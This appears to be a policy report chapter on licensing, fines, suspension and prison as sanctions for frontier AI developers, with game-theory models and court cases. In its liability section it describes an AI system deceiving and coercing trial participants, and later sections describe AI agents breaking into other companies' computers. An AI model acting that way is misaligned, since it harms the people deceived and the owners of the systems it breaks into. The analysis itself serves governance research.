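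Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image recognition system to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. Training Falcon, one of the best open language models of its day, took 384 chips and 60 days. Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost below $1 million, although the highest cloud price they quote would make it about $2.3 million. They concluded that licensing could achieve a delay of a few years at most.

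Their figures are old, but costs have kept falling. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expected any given capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $1 million three years later.

This argument is strong against expecting a licence to keep a capability out of circulation permanently, but weaker against licensing only the frontier. Ball doubts that a central government regulator would work well, but still thinks policy should concentrate on the frontier, because few companies work there and the state can see from their work what many others will soon be able to do. Even a few months' lead could be useful if software companies spent it fixing the flaws that a new model could exploit.

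Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best closed ones. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The first two suspension orders under the FRONTIER Act could last about four and a half months in total. On these figures, a downloadable model would match the suspended one's general abilities before the suspension ended, but not its hacking abilities, which were the government's main concern in June.

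Customers may switch to other models during a suspension. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned after the June 2026 shutdown that restricting access to American models could push other countries towards open and Chinese ones. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Huawei has been marketing DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. Ball notes that anyone who has a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with very little computing power. A suspension could therefore move some users from a model with imperfect safeguards to one whose safeguards have been removed.

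Developers can also threaten to move. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, and withdrew the threat two days later. A developer that moved would still need a deployment licence to sell to customers in the country it had left. The AI Act already covers foreign companies that sell models in the EU. A developer leaving the United States would also have to leave its American data centres behind, and would need the US government's permission to export many of the best chips.

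Controlling market access does less to limit developers' internal use of their models. A developer could run its riskiest tests abroad and sell nothing that came directly from them. A regulator could make the domestic deployment licence conditional on how the developer trained and tested its models everywhere, but it would need inspectors in other countries or trustworthy records from them.

### A model of punishment in an AI race

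*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses game theory to examine how punishment affects a race between AI developers. Two developers compete over many rounds for a large prize. In each round, a developer either pays for safety precautions or ignores them and moves faster by a factor of *s*. A developer that wins without taking precautions has a probability *p* of causing a disaster and losing everything it had gained. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns the most.

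Suppose ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and carries a 60% risk of disaster. The table leaves out the small income developers earn along the way and sets each developer's payoff at 1 when both are safe.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer's payoff | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer's payoff | 1.2 | 0.6 |

A developer that ignores safety while its rival does not wins the whole prize, worth 2, instead of sharing it. It also gets there 1.5 times as fast but has only a 40% chance of keeping the prize, so its expected payoff is 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. Each developer therefore earns more by ignoring safety, whatever its rival does, but if both ignore it, each gets 0.6 instead of the 1 it would get if both were safe.

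More generally, developers as a group do better by being safe if

p > 1 − 1/s

but copying the most successful strategy leads them to safety only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

At 1.5 times the speed, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, the developers need some outside pressure to develop safely. Below 33%, fast, unsafe development is better for the group in the model.

The punishment comes from a rival developer, not a regulator. A safe developer can slow down one that ignored safety in the previous round, for example by reporting it or refusing to collaborate, but it also slows itself down. Between the two thresholds, this made unsafe development rarer. Punishment that completely stopped the offender worked even if it also stopped the punisher. Below the lower threshold, punishment that slowed the offender a lot and the punisher only a little suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited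 the group. In this model, punishment that is too strong reduces useful innovation but does not reduce safety.

Rewarding safe developers by speeding up their work avoided that loss, but was usually no better than punishment at reducing dangerous behaviour. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and punishment when it is clearly high.

The results stayed the same when an unsafe developer could be caught and lose its income for that round, because the prize was so large that only speed mattered. This supports suspending a developer, which delays it, over fining it some of its current profit.

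The model probably overstates the risk of over-punishment. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, so a 30% chance of one can count as acceptable. If the model included harm to the public, punishment would do damage in a narrower range of cases. Developers in the model also always know who ignored safety, so nobody can conceal it.

Suspension might lead a developer to take more risks by putting it behind its rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were losing took more risks, though this came from an exploratory analysis of a short, simplified race. The finding hardly justifies avoiding suspension, but it does support inspecting a developer closely when it returns.

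Weak rules could also make AI less safe, according to a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In the model, one company builds an AI system and another adapts it. A low minimum standard could produce less safety than no standard at all. Other standards left both companies better off, because each could rely on the other to do its share.

### Protecting the companies in the lead

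Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry in a handful of companies. If thousands of applications relied on the same model, one security flaw could affect them all, and every employer using the model might reject a job applicant it rated badly. Licensed companies would also gain political influence and could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

Compliance costs favour large companies. A licence costing $20 million a year would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales. A threshold based on computing power also covers smaller companies as chips get cheaper. The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending tests would exempt most start-ups from its heavier duties, but a successful one would face them just as it became a serious competitor.

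Ball proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by competing private bodies that the government authorises. Developers that met these bodies' standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The threat of losing this protection would be more believable than the threat of losing a licence. But it would only weakly deter careless internal testing, because the protection would not cover harm that the developer caused itself.

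### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An official who can close a company can threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety. In early 2026, the Trump administration needed no licensing law to impose severe sanctions on Anthropic after the company refused to drop two safety restrictions.

The Defense Department wanted permission to use Anthropic's AI, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or invoke a law on essential supplies to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic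 as both a danger to national security and indispensable.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. In early March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

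Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the wider measures about a month after the announcement, and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Officials had mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once it was running on the department's systems. The day after the designation, the official who had written the risk assessment told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

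On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other statute, upholding the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This statute covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, whereas the one in the California case requires a risk from an "adversary". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive.

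The majority also rejected the constitutional claims, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority held that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough, and that the department had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's advocacy. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

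On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Defense Department can exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts, while the California injunction blocks the wider boycott.

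The government has a reasonable case for part of what it did. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeal, argues that a supplier cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. Judge Lin agreed that the department could choose another supplier. But the government went much further by forbidding the department's contractors to deal with Anthropic at all, and it conceded in court that no statute authorised this.

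If a licensing agency behaved in the same way, a developer could lose its licence for keeping a safeguard that officials disliked. Other developers would have a reason to install fewer safeguards, or to say less about what their models cannot safely do. But this danger would exist without a licensing law too, since the administration used other powers against Anthropic in February and again in June.

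### Limits on misuse

Under Judge Lin's ruling, the government should notify the company, disclose its unclassified reasons and let the company reply in writing before it imposes the sanction, unless there is a real emergency. In this case, a reply could have corrected the mistake about Anthropic's access to deployed models. The statute also required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure would work, but Judge Lin found no record that the department had considered any. A licensing law could similarly require the regulator to explain why extra conditions or a narrower suspension would not be enough.

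A fair hearing does not help much if the law allows the sanction for almost any reason. The two courts disagreed about the designation largely because the two statutes define the risk differently. A licensing law should therefore list the dangers that justify revocation, and state that criticising the government or refusing a customer does not justify it.

Judges are often reluctant to overrule officials on national security. In April, during a military conflict, the appeals court refused to pause the designation and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If the courts allowed Congress to create an independent licensing body whose members the President could not easily dismiss, that body would offer some protection before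 a case reached court.

All these protections take time, and a regulator may have only hours to stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act's short provisional orders would let it act that quickly, but the developer should then get a hearing within days from someone who took no part in the decision.

Formal procedures do not prevent informal threats. A developer may remove a safeguard or withdraw a model after one phone call, and a court would then have no order to review. RUSI argues that companies are especially exposed to this pressure when they negotiate with the government one at a time, and that a shared standard would help them resist it. It contrasts the EU's published powers to examine models with the classified American test. The law could also require officials to publish any request to withdraw or change a model, after a delay if the details were sensitive.

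## Which sanction suits which kind of harm?

Fair procedures slow a regulator down, and that delay matters far more for some harms than for others. The same is true of the other weaknesses of fines, licence sanctions and prison, so none of the three is the best deterrent in general.

### Rules before the harm or penalties after it

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared two ways of preventing accidents: setting safety rules in advance, and making whoever causes harm pay afterwards. He argued that the choice depends on whether the authority or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

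Developers know much more about their models than officials do, which is a reason to let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay for any harm. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm. A regulator that sets a safety standard also has to estimate what each precaution costs and how well it works. But this argument is weaker when a model's abilities surprise its developer too.

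Two considerations favour rules over lawsuits for the worst harms. No developer could pay for them in full, and the victims might never learn which model had helped an attacker. Lawsuits do cost nothing until someone is hurt, which saves a lot of money when harm is rare and thousands of companies could cause it. The saving is small for frontier AI because there are few developers to inspect.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that neither liability nor safety regulation is necessarily better than the other and that it is generally better to use both. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and companies take too little care if they might escape a suit or be unable to pay.

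Damages and fines for accidents come after the harm. Licence conditions are rules set beforehand, which regulators enforce by suspending the licence. Prison can be used either way, depending on whether the crime is causing harm or breaking a rule.

### Making developers pay the victims

People injured by an AI system can already sue the developer, usually by trying to prove negligence. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes strict liability instead, so that even careful developers would pay for the harm they cause. The law already applies strict liability to some dangerous activities, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

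Strict liability alone would not deter a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes making developers pay punitive damages for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Compensation comes to $10 million. If the jury also decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million. Weil suggests diverting part of such awards into an AI safety fund.

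Weil admits that American courts resist punitive damages many times larger than the compensation, and here they would be 200 times larger. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness before awarding them. The 0.2% figure would be a rough guess, and a jury that settled on 0.02% would award a tenth as much. Weil replies that regulators have to guess at the same risks, and must do so before anything has gone wrong.

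In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that the liability scheme fails for dangers that are unlikely to cause a small accident first. It could also charge too little for dangers that only sometimes cause one, unless juries raised their awards to make up for the cases that never reach court.

Weil would also require insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer would have to buy a policy or raise enough capital to insure itself before deploying a model, so insurers would in effect license deployment. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect by raising the cost of insuring against injury.

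Weil was responding to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which gave lawsuits a smaller role alongside regulation. Ramakrishnan has since argued in detail, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, for keeping negligence as the main rule. Many benefits of AI go to people who never pay the developer, and a court can weigh those benefits when it decides whether a release was careless. Ramakrishnan also relies on Shavell's point that a negligence rule can keep a company careful even when an accident would bankrupt it.

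In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause an accident costing $200 billion. The table also includes a developer with $130 billion, roughly what Anthropic held in cash and investments in September 2026. The last two columns show the cost of precautions plus the damages each developer would expect to pay under strict liability.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of the accident | Expected cost to society | Developer with $5 billion | Developer with $130 billion |
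|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $1.31 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $700 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $330 million |

Comprehensive precautions are best for society, but the smaller developer would choose basic ones. A negligence rule that required advanced precautions would lead it to adopt them, since spending $50 million would free it from liability. If the rule required comprehensive precautions, the developer would not comply, because they cost $200 million and it expects to lose only $60 million by being careless. Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence gives this developer a significant incentive to adopt either advanced or comprehensive precautions therefore seems too optimistic.

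The richer developer would choose comprehensive precautions even under strict liability. But if both of its options carried a 1% chance of disaster, it would have no financial reason to prefer the one that risked $1 trillion of damage over the one that risked $5 trillion, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits cannot be the main protection against such accidents, and that the law must also require developers to investigate and reduce risks beforehand.

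### A chatbot that gives dangerous advice

Suppose a chatbot with millions of users repeatedly gives some of them dangerous medical advice. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging such advice. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave her a schedule for reducing her epilepsy medicine and discouraged her from discussing it with her doctors. She died in February 2026. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that newer models are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

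Detection is fairly likely after a death or serious injury, because relatives may find the conversations and the developer may have records of them. Milder harm is easier to miss. Even when the conversation is available, the two sides may disagree about what caused the harm. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, which blamed misuse of ChatGPT.

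A rich developer can afford damages for individual deaths. Shavell notes that courts tend to base these damages on lost earnings, so they award little for the deaths of children and old people. He suggests adding a fine, paid to the state, which would increase deterrence without changing what the family receives. The fine could also be large enough to offset the damages a developer avoids when victims never sue.

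Lawsuits are slow. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after Wan died, and her parents sued more than eight months after her death. By then, suspending GPT-4o would have achieved little, but damages or a fine could still make the company more careful with later models.

If a model kept giving the same advice after a warning, a regulator could order the developer to block the subject or restrict who may use the service. The parents of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died by suicide want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until its safety has been independently verified, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

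The state can repay a mistaken fine and lift a mistaken restriction. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, whereas a complete suspension would take the service away from millions of people, some of whom get good advice from it. A restriction on one subject or age group would affect far fewer people.

Prison is usually a poor fit, because a chatbot's behaviour results from many people's decisions about its data, training and testing. There could be exceptions. Ramakrishnan notes that the Raine family accuses Altman of personally overruling safety staff who wanted more time for testing. OpenAI denies the allegations and says it tested the model thoroughly.

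### A model that could help make a biological weapon

If a developer releases a model with weak safeguards against helping people make biological weapons, outside testers have a good chance of finding the weakness before anyone is hurt, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. After an attack, it would be much harder to discover which model the attackers had used.

Ramakrishnan points out that this is especially difficult with a downloadable model, because the developer has no record of how people use it. Strict liability could therefore reward a developer for choosing the more dangerous form of release. A negligence rule has the same problem, but a jury can partly offset it by blaming the developer for that choice.

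No developer could pay full damages for a large attack. At $10 million per death, an attack that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, several times the value of any developer. A fine would also come too late to stop the attack. A regulator could suspend a model within hours if the developer ran it on its own servers. For a downloadable model, the government would need to require a deployment licence and refuse to grant it before the model was released.

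A mistaken suspension is expensive but temporary. On the earlier illustrative figures, suspending one of Anthropic's models for 45 days might cost the company $540 million in profit. If leaving a dangerous model available for those 45 days carries a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $10 billion. Even if the regulator were wrong nine times out of ten, each suspension would prevent an average of about $1 billion in expected harm. That is more than the lost profit, which leaves some room for losses to customers.

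A named executive may well have approved the release, so prison is more plausible here than in the chatbot case. If the executive had seen the failed safety tests, prosecutors might be able to prove recklessness, provided the law made such a release a crime. The threat of prosecution could make executives more careful, but convicting one would do nothing about a model already in circulation.

### A company that hides an incident

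In the last example, a developer's AI agents break into another company's computers, and the developer decides not to tell its regulator. The regulator is unlikely to find out unless an employee talks or the victim traces the attack. Slabe notes that Anthropic did not notice three break-ins by its own models until it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack, so even an honest developer may not know what it should report.

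The duty to report may also be unclear. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that an incident without physical damage might not meet the EU's definition of a serious incident, although the European Commission interprets the duty as covering serious cybersecurity breaches.

Damages deter concealment poorly because victims cannot sue over a break-in they don't know about. Other developers also lose the chance to fix the same fault, and that loss is hard to calculate. A fine doesn't require the state to prove that anyone was harmed, but it has to be large. If reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lost business, as in the earlier example, and the chance of discovery were 10%, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $200 million.

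Speed matters less here, unless the agents are still at large. Courts can't give back time in prison the way they can correct a mistaken fine, so prosecutors should have to prove that the person knew about the incident. This is easier to prove than in the other examples, because someone probably decided not to send the report and may have discussed it in writing. Prison would also punish that person, whereas suspending the company's models would punish customers who had no part in the concealment.

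The appropriate penalty depends on why a developer failed to report an incident on time. Slabe would accept strict liability for a missed reporting deadline, so the state could fine a late developer without proving what anyone knew. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that is successfully sued over harm it took no reasonable steps to discover and disclose. After a catastrophe, directors and officers might also have to pay personally if they had not hired independent investigators. Prison is best reserved for people who knew about an incident and deliberately hid it.

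### Why the ranking changes

| | Dangerous advice | Help with biological weapons | Hidden incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is detection? | Fairly likely after serious harm | Likely with testing before release, harder after an attack | Unlikely |
| Can money compensate for the harm? | Partly | No | Victims may not know about it |
| How fast is the sanction? | Fines take months or years, restrictions days | Suspension takes hours or days | Fines and trials take months or years |
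| Can anyone undo a mistake? | Yes | Yes for a suspension, no for a disaster | Yes for a fine, no for prison |
| Who bears the cost? | Shareholders if fined, users if suspended | The developer and its customers | Shareholders if fined, the individual if imprisoned |
| Did one person decide? | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |
| Best sanction | Fine, alongside damages | Refusal of a licence, or suspension | Fine for lateness, prison for deliberate concealment |
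| Next best | Targeted restriction | Prison for a knowing or reckless release | Suspension if the danger continues |

Fines suit the chatbot because the developer can pay for the harm and has time to learn from it. Suspension suits the biological weapons case because a mistaken suspension does far less damage than a mistaken release. The hidden incident is unlikely to be detected, so the penalty needs to be severe, and prison can be severe without interrupting the service.

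A single fact can change these rankings. If executives knew that the chatbot was giving dangerous advice and hid this from the regulator, the case for prison would be much stronger. If the hidden break-in were still going on, the regulator should stop the agents before deciding whom to punish.

### Using the sanctions together

Suppose a developer's agents break into a hospital's computers and the developer reports it two weeks late. The regulator fines the developer for each day of delay. The report shows that the developer did not properly isolate its tests from the internet, so the regulator gives it a week to fix this. If it fails, the regulator suspends the tests. If an executive then tells staff to continue the tests in secret, prosecutors can charge that executive with knowingly defying the order.

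In the pyramid of sanctions, a regulator escalates when a company refuses to cooperate. Under this scheme, each penalty also applies to a different kind of conduct. A developer that reports late but fixes the fault never faces suspension, and nobody goes to prison for an honest mistake. Each step makes the next easier to use, since the report gives the regulator evidence for a suspension order, and a breach of that order is a clear offence for prosecutors to charge. The threat of prison makes it harder for a rich company to treat the daily fine for defiance as a business expense.

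Lawsuits can add pressure where no rule exists. Weil argues that regulators are good at making companies adopt established precautions but poor at making them look for new ones. A developer that must pay for any harm it causes has a reason to keep looking for new precautions.

Ramakrishnan warns that a developer expecting a ruinous court judgment might take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. A regulator could also guard against this by suspending the developer's riskiest work until the case is over.

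### A single ranking for every violation

One published ranking of compliance incentives for AI companies, written with a planned British law in mind, gives each penalty a single rating that covers every kind of violation. Blocking a model's release, large fines, exclusion from public contracts, and prison or professional bans for executives all receive its highest rating for likely impact. The ranking does note that blocking a release would be excessive for a badly completed form.

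The ranking rates each penalty's impact assuming that the government introduces it and enforces the law reasonably well. That leaves out much of what separates the penalties in practice, because regulators use some far more readily than others. The ranking gives little reason for rating prison highly beyond executives' wish to avoid jail, and South Korea's experience shows that this may not be enough to make large companies safer. It also cites British banking as a precedent for personal liability, although no senior manager is known to have been convicted under the criminal offence there.

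Its more original proposal is to cap fines at the estimated cost of training the company's largest model, so a fine for Google's AI work wouldn't depend on its search revenue. But training costs may have little to do with what a company gains from a violation or the harm the violation causes. If an illegal early release brought the $11 billion gain estimated earlier, a developer that had spent $1 billion training its largest model would be fined at most an eleventh of that gain.
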